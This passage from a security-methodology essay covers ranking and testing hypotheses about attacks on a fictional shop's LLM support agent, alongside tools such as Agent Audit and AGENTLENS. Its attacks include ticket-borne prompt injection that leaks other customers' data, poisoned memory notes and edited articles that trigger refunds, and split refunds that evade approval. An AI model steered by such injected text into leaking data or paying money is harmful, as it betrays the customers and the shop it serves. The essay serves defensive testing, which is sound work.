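They also have to check that the refund happened by the path in the hypothesis. In the test of H3, the second customer's own message might persuade the agent to pay, and the payment records would look the same. Liang and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they counted an attack only if it matched a path the system had already reported for that flaw. This kept the system from getting credit for finding one flaw and exploiting an easier one. They listed other genuine discoveries separately. The shop's reviewers could likewise record the persuasive message as a new hypothesis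 and leave H3 unconfirmed.

The rule behind H4, "Refunds above £100 need approval", is ambiguous because the limit could apply to a payment, an order, a customer or a month. If the payment code adds up refunds by order, H4 is false for one order, but a customer with three orders could still collect £270 without approval. The shop has to decide what the limit applies to before the test, or people will argue afterwards about whether the result counts.

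H5 has a similar problem. If the returns policy appears only in the articles, someone who alters an article has also altered the policy, and a verifier that consulted the articles would approve the refund. The testers need a copy of the policy that the attacker can't edit. They also need to say who the attacker is. H5 assumes a dishonest employee, so an outsider whose ticket staff paste into an article would need a separate hypothesis.

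### The premises of H1

H1 bundles together several claims, and the reviewer can test them separately.

| Premise | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Text from a stranger's ticket enters the model's input | Code |
| The lookup tool accepts an identifier that a stranger could know, such as an email address | Code |
| The tool returns whichever account the model names, and the service token can read it | Code and permissions |
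| The returned details enter the model's input | Code |
| The email tool sends what the model writes without checking it for account data | Code |
| Some ticket text makes the model look up another customer's account | Model's behaviour |
| The same text makes the model put the details in its email | Model's behaviour |

The attack works only if every premise is true, so one false premise refutes H1. The premises about code are worth checking first, because they are either true or false for a given version of the system. For instance, if the lookup tool accepts only long random account numbers, a stranger who knows only a customer's email address can't look up the account, and H1 is refuted without running the model.

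Engineers already divide claims this way when they argue that a system is safe. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes how they split a claim about software into sub-claims and connect each one to its evidence. Defenders need every necessary sub-claim of a safety argument to hold, but they need only one premise of an attack hypothesis to fail, because the attacker depends on all of them.

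The words "the same text" in the last premise prevent a mistake. Suppose the testers find one ticket that makes the model look up another customer, and a different ticket that makes it email details already in its input. They have evidence that the model can do each thing, but H1 requires one ticket that does both. In symbols, if L(t) means that ticket *t* causes the lookup and E(t) means that it causes the email, then

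∃t L(t) and ∃t E(t) do not imply ∃t (L(t) and E(t)),

where ∃t means "there is some ticket *t* such that". The two tickets would be a good reason to try combining them, but the result of that attempt is what counts.

H2 has the same lookup premises as H1, but the model also has to put the details in a URL, and the fetch tool has to accept it. For H3, the model has to behave badly twice, by saving a false note in one session and acting on it in a later one. The code has to load the note into the later session, and the payment code has to pay without checking the order.

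H4 depends mostly on whether the payment code adds up refunds. Its only premise about the model is that the model will request several refunds. That may not take an injection, since a customer could send three ordinary complaints. A reviewer looking only for prompt injection would probably miss H4.

H5 holds only if an employee can change an article unnoticed, the payment code leaves the returns policy to the model, and the model follows what the article says. The shop wants the model to follow its articles, so training it to resist suspicious instructions may help less here than against H1.

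### "Some ticket works" and "no ticket works"

Suppose that the code premises of H1 are all true. What remains is a claim that some ticket works. The shop would like to be able to say that no ticket works. Write S(t) for "ticket *t* can make the agent email another customer's data to the sender". The two claims are then

- H1: ∃t S(t), or "some ticket works"
- the shop's claim: ∀t not S(t), or "every ticket fails".

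H1 is the negation of the shop's claim, so one successful ticket shows that H1 is true and the shop is wrong. A failed ticket doesn't show which is true, because people can write an enormous number of other tickets, and even the same ticket might succeed on another run.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper drew attention to this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with the claims "unicorns exist" and "all swans are white". Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere, and no number of white swans can conclusively verify that all swans are white. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, recommends stating a proposed solution precisely enough for others to criticise, then trying as hard as possible to overthrow it. A reviewer who believes H1 should therefore look for the line of code that would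 block the attack. If the shop believes that no ticket works, its testers should write the best tickets they can.

There are two ways to make H1 refutable. One is to look for a false premise in the code, which would refute H1 for every ticket at once. This still relies on assumptions about the attacker, such as that a stranger can't log in as someone else. Herley points out that a successful attack will expose a wrong assumption about what attackers *cannot* do. If the shop wrongly assumes that attackers *can* do something, nothing that happens will reveal the error.

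The other way is to set a limit. Herley shows that a claim that something will happen, with no time limit, can be verified but never falsified. "Some ticket works" has the same defect. "These two testers will find a working ticket within a week" can be falsified. But this claim is weaker than H1, and refuting it leaves open whether a third tester, or the same two with another week, would have found one.

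How much the shop can learn from a week of failed attacks depends on how good the test was. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it was. She calls that probability the *severity* of the test. Mayo (2004) applies the idea to failed searches, arguing that finding no error is a good indication that there is none only if the search would very probably have found one that was there. Ten tickets that politely ask for a stranger's phone number are not a severe test of the claim that no ticket works. The test is considerably more severe if skilled testers spend a week rewriting each failed ticket in light of the agent's response, though it is hard to say by how much.

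The testers can partly check whether their tickets are good enough to expose a weakness by trying them on a copy of the agent that they know to be vulnerable, perhaps one with an older model that has leaked data before. If the tickets fail there too, their failure against the real agent is very little evidence that it is secure. If they work on the copy, their failure against the real agent is stronger evidence, but the real agent's weaknesses may be harder to find.

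The verifier needs a similar check. Before adding a flaw to their test cases, Liang and colleagues ran a known attack on it to make sure that the target worked and that the verifier could detect a success. For H1, a tester could email the invented phone number to the sender's mailbox by hand. If the verifier doesn't detect that email, the agent may have seemed secure only because the test copy's mail server was broken.

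H1 is true if the number arrives by the path it describes, and false if a premise about the code is false. If the testers try for their full week and nothing arrives, none of Weissman's three verdicts fits, because H1 has been tested but not shown to be false. The better entry is "not confirmed" from his sheet, followed by what they tried. Weissman also wanted the entry to say whether the result came from a live test, an observation or a thought experiment, so that a later reader doesn't take a week of failed tickets as proof that the code enforces a check.

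## Ranking the hypotheses

One tester would need 18 hours to test all five hypotheses about the support agent, based on the estimates below. Larger reviews produce more hypotheses than the team can test. Weissman estimated that a team of four, given six months and a weakly protected system, would write about 1,000 flaw sheets and assess the 400 or so with the highest priority, leaving about 600 unexamined.

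### Likelihood, harm and the cost of the test

A label such as "high risk" usually mixes up three things: how likely the flaw is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how much work it would take to test for it. A flaw can rate high on one and low on another. H4, the split refund, is likely and takes an hour to test, but each attack costs the shop only a few hundred pounds. H3, the note that causes a refund in another customer's session, could do more damage because it keeps working after the attacker has left. But it is less likely, and testing it takes two sessions per run and repeated comparisons with the note deleted.

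The probability is the reviewer's degree of belief that the hypothesis is true, which differs from the attack success rate. A ticket that works once in a hundred tries is enough to make H1 true, so a reviewer could be 90% sure of H1 and still expect almost every attempt to fail. The success rate is part of the harm estimate because it affects how much damage an attacker could do with a given number of tickets.

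How easily an attacker could exploit the flaw also belongs with the harm, though it can be confused with the effort of testing for it. According to ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, testers rank flaws by the probability that they exist, the ease of exploiting them and the extent of control they would give. Weissman used the tester's effort to confirm the flaw instead of the attacker's ease of exploiting it. In H5, a dishonest employee could alter a knowledge-base article in a minute, but the testers need about three hours to compare enough runs with and without the alteration.

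### Nine ranks and a work factor

On each of Weissman's sheets, the team rates the probability and the damage as high, medium or low. The two letters, with probability first, give nine ranks from HH to LL. The team rates the work factor on the same scale in a separate field. A flaw that would take a lot of work to demonstrate, such as Weissman's example of breaking an encryption code, gets less attention even if it ranks HH. The sheet about the vendor's preset password had the best possible combination, HH with a low work factor.

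The team also sorts the sheets by area of the system's design, so each member can take a list in an area they know. They usually study only the sheets ranked high or medium. The order changes as they work, because a confirmed flaw often raises the priority of other sheets. Managers also reassign people and sheets to balance the workload.

This is quick to apply, but Weissman did not say how far a high work factor should move a sheet down the list. A reviewer can work that out by putting numbers on the three estimates.

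### Probability times harm, divided by hours

Suppose the agent is already in use and each real flaw harms the shop every hour until it is found. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, *h* the harm per hour if it is, and *c* the hours its test takes. The expected harm per hour is then *p* × *h* until the test is finished.

Now take two tests, A and B, that stand next to each other in the queue. If A goes first, B's result arrives *c*_A hours later than it otherwise would, at an expected cost of *p*_B*h*_B*c*_A. If B goes first, the delay to A costs *p*_A*h*_A*c*_B. The choice makes no difference to any other test. A should therefore go first when

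*p*_A*h*_A ÷ *c*_A > *p*_B*h*_B ÷ *c*_B.

Any queue not sorted by this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the expected loss. The best queue therefore runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. If all the harms are equal, the ratio becomes the probability divided by the time the test takes. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects, uses the same rule: the searcher looks first where an hour's work is most likely to find the object.

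The estimates for the support agent are invented, like the shop.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Harm (0–10) | Hours | Probability × harm | Divided by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Ticket leaks account data by email | 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| H2. Ticket leaks account data in a URL | 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| H3. Note causes a refund in a later session | 0.3 | 9 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| H4. Split refunds avoid approval | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
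| H5. Altered article causes a refund | 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The order is H4, H1, H2, H5, H3. Probability times harm alone would give H1, H2, H4, H3, H5. H4 moves from third to first because testing it delays the other tests by only an hour.

To see how much the order of the tests matters, we can multiply each hypothesis's expected harm by the hour its test ends and add up the results. A lower total is better.

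| Order | Sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × harm ÷ hours | H4, H1, H2, H5, H3 | 104.0 |
| Probability alone | H4, H1, H2, H3, H5 | 106.7 |
| Probability × harm | H1, H2, H4, H3, H5 | 113.4 |
| Random order, on average | (any) | 174.7 |
| Harm alone | H2, H3, H1, H5, H4 | 191.1 |

Dividing probability times harm by test hours gives a ranking only about 8% better than probability times harm without the division. Sorting by harm alone is worse than a random order, because it puts the nine-hour test of H3 ahead of two quick tests that are more likely to find something. Doing the shortest tests first would give the best order here, provided H2 went before H5, which takes the same time.

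Weissman's letters give almost the same order as the arithmetic. If we divide the probabilities and the harms into thirds, H4 ranks HM, H1 and H2 rank MH, H3 ranks LH and H5 ranks LM. H3's high work factor could then move it below H5, leaving the tie between H1 and H2 as the only difference. For a list this short, a reviewer might reasonably use the letters to save time.

### What the rule takes for granted

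The derivation assumes that delay costs money. A shop that has not launched its agent loses nothing while the testers work, so the order matters only if the testing might stop early. Sorting by the ratio still makes sense if nobody knows when the testing will stop, since it tends to help testers find the most harm in the first few hours.

Following this order may not be best when there is a known deadline, because an unfinished test may be worth nothing. With 15 hours, a tester who followed the order would finish H4, H1, H2 and H5 in nine hours, then run out of time on H3. Those four hypotheses have a combined expected harm of 13.7. Testing H3 instead of H5 would take exactly 15 hours and raise the total to 15.2. When the hours are fixed, the reviewer should therefore compare sets of tests that fit within them, which is easy to do by hand for five hypotheses.

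The rule also assumes that each test gives a definite answer, but a failed search for a working ticket leaves H1 open. Suppose that, if H1 is true, two hours of trying would reveal it seven times out of ten. After two fruitless hours, the probability of H1 falls to

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.31.

Two more hours on H1 would then have a ratio of about 1.2, down from 2.4, while H2's ratio is 1.5. The two hypotheses aren't independent. If they were, the testers should leave H1 for now and turn to H2.

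### Testing a shared premise

H1, H2 and H3 all require that text in a ticket can steer the agent's tool calls. Suppose the reviewer gives this premise a probability of 0.75. Because H1 requires the premise, its probability given the premise is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The same division gives 0.67 for H2 and 0.4 for H3.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | If the premise is true | Ratio if true | If the premise is false |
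|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0 |
| H3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A tester could check the premise by submitting a ticket meant to make the agent fetch a page on the testers' own server, then looking for the request in the server's log. This test involves no customer data or money. If the request arrives, H1 ties with H4 at the top of the list, and H3 ties with H5 at the bottom. If the premise is false, the testers can drop three hypotheses and save 14 of their 18 hours.

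The expected saving is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 hours, so the check is worth doing if it takes less time than that. In general, if a premise is true with probability *q*, and the tests that depend on it take *C* hours in total, checking it first saves (1 − *q*) × *C* hours on average. This assumes that the testers would otherwise run all the dependent tests, and that the check can show that the premise is false.

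The second supposition is too generous for a premise about the model, because a better ticket might still have worked even if the log stays empty. Suppose the check detects steering four times out of five when steering is possible. An empty log then lowers the probability of the premise from 0.75 to about 0.38 and halves the probabilities of H1, H2 and H3. The order of the five tests stays the same, but the case for spending nine hours on H3 is weaker, since it now has a 15% chance of being true.

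Premises about code are easier to settle. H1 and H2 both depend on the lookup tool returning another customer's account, which the reviewer can check with a direct call in perhaps ten minutes. Even if the reviewer is 90% sure that the tool will return it, the check saves half an hour on average (0.1 × 5 hours).

The shared premise also affects when to give up on H1. Two hours of failed tickets could mean that tickets can't steer the agent, which would count against H2 as well. If H1 and H2 are otherwise unconnected, H2's probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 and its ratio to 1.1. H1's ratio is 1.2, so neither test is clearly the better use of the next hour. A short check of whether tickets can steer the agent would probably be better than either.

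As Weissman observed, a confirmed flaw can raise the priority of others. If the testers confirm H1, for example, they also confirm that tickets can steer the agent, which makes H2 and H3 more likely. But if the shop then repairs the lookup tool, the test of H2 will find nothing left to repair, so adding the harms of H1 and H2 counts part of the benefit twice.

### The severe hypothesis at the bottom of the list

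H3 ranks last, despite tying with H2 for the highest harm score, because its expected harm is only 2.7 and its test takes nine hours. The other four hypotheses have a combined expected harm of 13.7 and can all be tested in the same nine hours, so anyone who wants to test H3 first has to justify delaying them.

A hypothesis ranked last often goes untested, because new hypotheses keep arriving and some are quicker to test. If a team always sorts by this ratio, its estimate for H3 may remain a guess. Slow methods can still threaten the shop, because an attacker may be willing to spend weeks on one that the testers abandoned after a day.

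One answer is to reserve part of the testing time for severe hypotheses that take long to test. With 15 hours, reserving nine for H3 works better than following the list. With ten hours, the same reserve would leave time only for H4, and the expected harm covered by the completed tests would fall from 13.7 to 5.9. A second tester makes the decision much easier, because one person can test H3 while the other works through the rest, and both finish after nine hours.

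Splitting the test often saves time compared with reserving hours for all of it. H3 requires the code to load a note made from one customer's ticket into another customer's session. Suppose a tester can check this in an hour, and the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the code loads the note. If it doesn't, H3 is false and the shop saves the other eight hours. If it does, H3's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the ratio for the remaining eight hours is 0.5 × 9 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56, which puts H3 ahead of H5.

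The harm scale may also be at fault. H3 would need a harm score above 12 to pass H5's ratio of 0.4, but the scale stops at 10, which would give H3 only 0.33. If the shop believes one false note could cause hundreds of refunds before anyone noticed, while an altered article would cause a handful, then scores of 9 and 6 badly understate the difference. An estimate in pounds would be rough, but it could show that one harm is 50 times another.

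### A score computed from a graph

Some automated tools now rank attack paths themselves. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe a program that draws a graph of an agent's components and marks the weaknesses and safeguards on it. The program then traces paths from the places where outside content enters to security-critical operations. After removing paths that duplicate others, it gives each remaining path a priority:

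priority = 0.7 × (*V* ÷ largest *V*) − 0.3 × (*L* ÷ largest *L*).

*V* is the sum of the severity scores of all the weaknesses on the path, and *L* is the path's length. The largest values are taken from the remaining paths. Length is a proxy for difficulty, because a longer path passes through more components, so more things can stop the attack. Lv and colleagues set the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 empirically.

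Adding up the severities is questionable because the sum rises equally whether the attacker has to exploit three weaknesses in sequence or needs only one of the three. Needing all three makes the attack less likely, since each step can fail, while having three alternatives makes it more likely. The sum also doesn't measure the harm, which depends on the operation at the end of the path, such as a £90 refund, and not on the number or severity of the weaknesses leading to it.

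Dividing by the largest value causes a less obvious problem, which three made-up paths illustrate.

| Path | Severities | Length | Priority with A and B only | Priority after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | (not yet found) | 0.40 |

At first B ranks above A. When the program finds C, the largest severity doubles from 12 to 24, so differences in severity count for half as much, while differences in length count as before. A now ranks above B, although neither path has changed. A reviewer who used this formula would have to rerank the whole list after every addition, and might find it hard to explain the new order to the testers.

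The formula also has no term for the time a test takes. This hardly mattered in the study, because the program needed only about 40 minutes per agent for the whole audit, and Lv and colleagues tested every path that remained. The ranking therefore changed only the order of the tests. The researchers also compared the full program with four reduced versions, such as one without the graph, but all four kept the ranking. Their results, with 44 confirmed vulnerabilities from 70 paths, could show whether the high-priority paths succeeded more often. The formula is plausible, but there is no evidence for or against it until somebody does that analysis.

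### Severity scores for known flaws

Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the base score depends partly on what an attacker needs, such as privileges or another person's cooperation. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in others connected to it. The base score leaves out the probability that the flaw exists, since people normally apply CVSS to known flaws. It also leaves out the effort a test takes. A CVSS score could therefore inform the harm column for H1 to H5, but it can't replace the table.

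OWASP has extended CVSS to agents with its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The idea is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous, so the system starts from the CVSS score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*] × *M*.

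*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of the scores for ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools and memory between sessions. Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1. With *F* = 6.5, *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1, its AIVSS score is 7.1, which moves it from the "low" band to "high".

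The formula is less useful for ranking several hypotheses about one agent. Suppose a reviewer scores the ten factors once for the support agent and gets a total of 5.5. With *T* = 0.97 and *M* = 1, flaws with CVSS scores of 4 and 8 receive 7.2 and 9.1. Because *F*, *T* and *M* are the same for every flaw, the order cannot change, and the gap shrinks from four points to less than two. OWASP intends assessors to score the factors separately for each vulnerability. This can change the order, but the change then depends on small judgements, such as whether the agent's memory matters as much to H1 as to H3.

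In OWASP's ten worked examples, only one pair changes places after the adjustment, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle the CVSS order. A cascading failure rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both end up in the "critical" band, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal. The ten CVSS scores cover all four bands from "low" to "critical". After the adjustment, seven are critical and three are high, so a team that followed OWASP's advice would have only two groups to rank.

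AIVSS can also give safeguards too little credit. The lowest value of *M* removes only a third of the score, because OWASP holds that no safeguard can fully control an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP calls this minimum provisional and invites data to correct it. But some of the support agent's safeguards don't depend on its behaviour. If the payment code enforces the £100 rule, the hypothesis that a ticket can obtain £5,000 in one payment without approval is false, but AIVSS would still give it up to 6.7 points.

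AIVSS seems more useful after testing, when the shop decides what to fix. OWASP suggests that if a flaw has a low CVSS score and a high AIVSS score, the shop should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the flaw alone would achieve little. This advice is sensible, and a reviewer could follow it without relying on the exact scores.

### Ordered categories and people who disagree

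OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, which means they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them, and advises against averaging them. But the AIVSS formula subtracts CVSS scores from 10 and multiplies the result, which makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores are meaningful. The same objection applies to the harm scores for H1 to H5, because multiplying a harm score of 8 by a probability of 0.6 makes sense only if 8 represents twice as much harm as 4.

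The best-known criticism of such scales concerns the risk matrix, a grid that converts a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority level. Weissman's nine ranks form a small risk matrix. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Such a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

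Weissman's letters can produce the second kind of error. A flaw with a probability of 0.7 and a harm of 1 ranks HL, while a flaw with a probability of 0.65 and a harm of 9 ranks MH. Sorting by probability first puts HL ahead of MH, although the second flaw's expected harm is about eight times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a similar reversal from Cox, involving fuel leakage and a US military safety standard. It proposes replacing the categories with attack trees that contain actual quantities.

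Cox found that matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Security flaws may well follow this pattern, since designers probably take more care over the operations that could do the most damage. The support agent shows a mild form of it, because its most likely flaw does the least harm. The letters still ranked its five hypotheses well, so the criticism is more a reason to check a ranking, and perhaps to calculate the close cases, than a reason to stop using letters.

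Scoring hypotheses with numbers still requires judgement. Cox also argued that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two people may therefore give opposite ratings to the same risks. With H2, one reviewer might score the harm at 4 because they imagine a single phone number leaking, while another might score it at 10 because they imagine an attacker repeating the attack until they have every customer's record. Both scores are reasonable because H2 doesn't specify how many records the attacker gets. Reviewers should agree on that number before scoring.

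AIVSS scores can be just as sensitive. In another of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a public-relations agent uses for its facts. OWASP gives the agent's tools half a point, which makes the final score 8.9, or "high". A second assessor might reasonably consider publishing to be a powerful tool and give it the full point, which would raise the score to 9.1, or "critical". OWASP tells users to act on differences that cross a boundary between bands.

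Two reviewers scoring the list separately would show where they disagree. They need to resolve only the disagreements that affect the order. H4 would lose its lead over H1 if its probability fell from 0.8 to below 0.6, and two competent reviewers could easily differ by that much. But putting them in the wrong order would do little harm, because the two tests take only three hours together. H2 stays ahead of H5 unless one of the estimates is off by a factor of nearly four, so a long discussion of those two would probably take more time than it saved.

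### What would show that a ranking works

A ranking works if it leads testers to serious flaws sooner than a simpler order would. To check this, a team could write down its ranking before testing, test every hypothesis, and record the hours each test took and the harm it confirmed. It could then work out how quickly other orders would have found the same flaws. These should include a random order and one that runs the shortest tests first. On the support agent's estimates, running the shortest tests first would do as well as the full formula, and a more complicated score isn't worth the effort unless it does better.

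Testers who know that a hypothesis ranks near the top may try more tickets before giving up, and so confirm more of the hypotheses they expected to confirm. The team can reduce this bias by fixing the effort for each test in advance and by giving the tests to people who haven't seen the ranking.

The team can also check its probabilities against the test results. Of 20 hypotheses rated at 0.8, about 16 should be true. If testing confirms eight and refutes most of the rest, the reviewers are overconfident and should lower their estimates. Five hypotheses are far too few for this check. The estimates for H1 to H5 imply that 2.4 of them are true on average, and almost any result would be compatible with that. A company would need to combine the records of many reviews and decide how to count hypotheses that testing neither confirmed nor refuted.

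Testing only the top of the list cannot show whether the ranking is any good. If Weissman's team confirms many flaws among its 400 highest sheets, the other 600 might contain just as many. The least expensive remedy is to test a random sample of the sheets that the ranking would have discarded. Suppose the team tests 30 of the 600 and all 30 turn out to be false. If one in ten of the discarded sheets described a real flaw, a result like that would be unlikely, with a probability of

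0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The team could then be fairly confident that the true share is below one in ten, but that could still mean dozens of real flaws among the 600.

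## What reading the system can confirm

Whatever order the testers choose, they can start on each hypothesis by reading the system's code, configuration and permissions. A claim is *confirmed by construction* when it follows from these, regardless of what the model does. It is *confirmed by run* when a check outside the agent detected the forbidden outcome in a recorded execution. Neither phrase seems to be an established term.

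They roughly match the two ways Weissman's teams confirmed flaws. In *desk checking*, an evaluator took a flaw sheet, studied the code and design documents, looked at earlier test results and talked to colleagues. Evaluators spent at most a few days on each sheet, and one person finished 10 to 20 a month. In *live testing*, someone wrote and ran a short program aimed at a single flaw.

The match isn't exact, because desk checking ended in a judgement of how likely the flaw was, whereas confirmation by construction needs every step to follow from the one before. Also, some live tests don't involve the model. A tester who calls the lookup tool directly learns what the code does, so the result supports a confirmation by construction even though the tester ran code.

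### Letting the model do anything

Since the model is unpredictable, a reader assumes that it might produce any output. Let *t* be the content an attacker supplies, *m* the outputs the model produces in response, and B(*t*, *m*) the statement that the forbidden outcome follows. Reading can then give three results:

- ∀*t* ∀*m* not B(*t*, *m*). No content leads to the outcome, whatever the model does, so the hypothesis is false.
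- ∃*t* ∀*m* B(*t*, *m*). Some content leads to the outcome whatever the model does, so the hypothesis is confirmed by construction. The ticket attachment that exploits an outdated library would be an example.
- The outcome is possible, but only if the model makes particular choices. Someone has to run the system to find out whether it makes them.

Most hypotheses about prompt injection that reading doesn't rule out end up in the last group. For these, the reader has confirmed a premise of the hypothesis, that nothing outside the model prevents the attack, but the attack may still fail.

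| Method | What it can confirm | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | That a control is absent, or that an attack works without the model's help | Any attack that the code or permissions block |
| Running | That an attack works | Only a claim with a limit, such as "these testers will succeed within a week" |

A failed run can't refute a claim that sets no limit on the number of attempts, because the next ticket might succeed. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, applies this rule to its own results. Its map of tested attacks keeps failed attempts separate from confirmed ones and doesn't treat the failures as proof of security. The point where an attempt stalled becomes a target for further testing.

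Reading can wrongly rule out an attack if the reader's model of the system is incomplete. For example, a proof that no ticket can reach the accounts is invalid if the reader overlooked a second tool that can fetch them. A single successful run of the attack would expose the mistake.

### The lookup tool and its token

To check H1, the claim that someone can use a ticket to obtain another customer's data by email, the reviewer reads the lookup tool's code. Suppose the tool takes a customer ID from the model and returns that customer's record from the database without comparing the ID to the ticket's sender. Suppose also that the database settings let the service token read every account. The lookup will then succeed for any customer the model names. Reading the code and settings establishes this for every account, while direct calls would establish it only for the accounts tested.

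Reading the code can't show whether a ticket will get the model to ask for somebody else's account and then email the details, so testing those two steps requires running the system.

The shop could make the run unnecessary by having the ticket system issue a new token for each session that can read only the sender's own account. H1 would then be false whatever the model did, because the database would refuse requests for other accounts even if the lookup tool had a bug. A check inside the tool would also refute H1, but the reviewer would have to read all the tool's code that touches an account, and read it again after every edit.

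The reviewer still has to find out how the ticket system identifies the sender. If it relies on the "From" line of an email, which is easy to forge, a stranger could get a token for the victim's account.

The narrow token blocks only the path in H1. The agent's notes might contain another customer's phone number from an earlier session, which an attacker could extract through a ticket without any lookup. The reviewer should record this as a new hypothesis, because refuting H1 doesn't rule it out even though the forbidden outcome is the same.

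### A proof about refunds

H4 is the claim that a customer can get several refunds under £100 that together exceed the limit. The payment code allows this because it compares each request with £100 and never adds up earlier refunds.

We can describe the mistake more exactly with what Weissman calls the "Induction Hypothesis", the theory behind the US government's criteria for trusted systems. Under this hypothesis, if a system starts in a secure state, changes only through a fixed set of operations, and every operation preserves the security property, then every state it can reach is secure.

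Suppose the shop decides that the limit applies to each order. The property is then that the unapproved refunds on an order total at most £100. Let *u* be that total so far and *a* the amount of the next request. The current code pays without approval whenever *a* ≤ 100. Starting from *u* = 0, one refund of £90 leaves the property true, but a second raises *u* to 180 and makes it false, so the operation doesn't preserve the property.

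The repaired code would pay without approval only if

*u* + *a* ≤ 100.

The new total is then at most £100 after every unapproved payment. By induction, this holds for every sequence of requests and every ticket that might have led the model to make them, which is more cases than testing could cover.

The proof has three conditions, and Weissman recommends looking for flaws in each. The starting state would be wrong if the shop imported some already refunded orders with *u* set to zero. The set of operations would be incomplete if staff could also issue refunds from a web page that doesn't update *u*. The payment operation might not preserve the property if two requests arrived together, because both could read *u* = 0 before either had recorded its payment. The Michigan students found this same mistake.

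Even the present code alone doesn't quite confirm H4, because the model has to request the refunds. That could easily happen if, for example, a customer complained about three items in one order and the model reasonably requested a refund for each.

### Programs that read code

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that does some of this reading automatically. The program, Agent Audit, checks an agent's Python code and configuration files before deployment.

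For the code, the tool uses *taint analysis*, which follows untrusted data through a program. It marks a function's inputs, the model's replies and data from web requests as untrusted, then traces where each value goes. If an untrusted value reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database, the tool reports a finding with a confidence score.

The score starts at 0.90 inside a function that the model can call as a tool and at 0.55 elsewhere. The program multiplies the score by 0.20 if the value passes through a check it recognises, and it hides findings that score below 0.30. On these figures alone, one recognised check is enough to hide a finding in a tool, since 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. One of the recognised checks tests only a value's type, which keeps out an attacker's text when the required type is a number but not when it is text.

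The support agent's lookup tool would be a harder case. A careful programmer would use a parameterised query, which keeps the customer's ID separate from the database command so that an attacker can't add commands. Agent Audit counts this as a safeguard, and it does stop that attack. In H1, however, the stranger doesn't need to change the command. The tool sends a well-formed request for the wrong person's record, and the program has no rule about whose record the tool may request.

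Agent Audit also checks for passwords and keys left in files, excessive privileges on the computer, and unsafe settings in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. For example, one rule flags a tool server that can reach too much of the file system. Findings like this are the easiest to confirm by reading the system, because the setting either grants the access or doesn't.

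In 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, the program found 40 of the flaws and raised six false alarms. Its developers built the test set themselves, so it may do worse on unfamiliar software. The program follows data only within a single function and never tries an attack.

### Agents that do not stop

Hou, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026) built a second program, IAL-Scan, to find loops in which nothing limits how often an agent calls its model and tools. A single ticket that triggers such a loop could run up a large bill.

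IAL-Scan draws a graph of the agent's calls to models, tools and other agents. It looks for cycles in the graph that an outsider can reach and that repeat something costly. Then it checks whether a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner step may not help if an outer loop keeps restarting that step. The program also doesn't count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit, so it makes the same assumption about the model that we made for H1.

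One of its findings was in an example assistant that NVIDIA published. When the model returned an empty reply, the code added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again, with no limit on retries. Each retry also made the model's input longer.

The program reported 74 loops in 6,549 projects. Two of the researchers read the code for each loop, consulting a third where necessary, and confirmed that 68 had no limit. Only running the system would show how often a model would keep returning empty replies and how much that would cost. In the other six cases, the loop was real but had a limit that the program hadn't recognised. One agent, for example, relied on its framework's default of three iterations.

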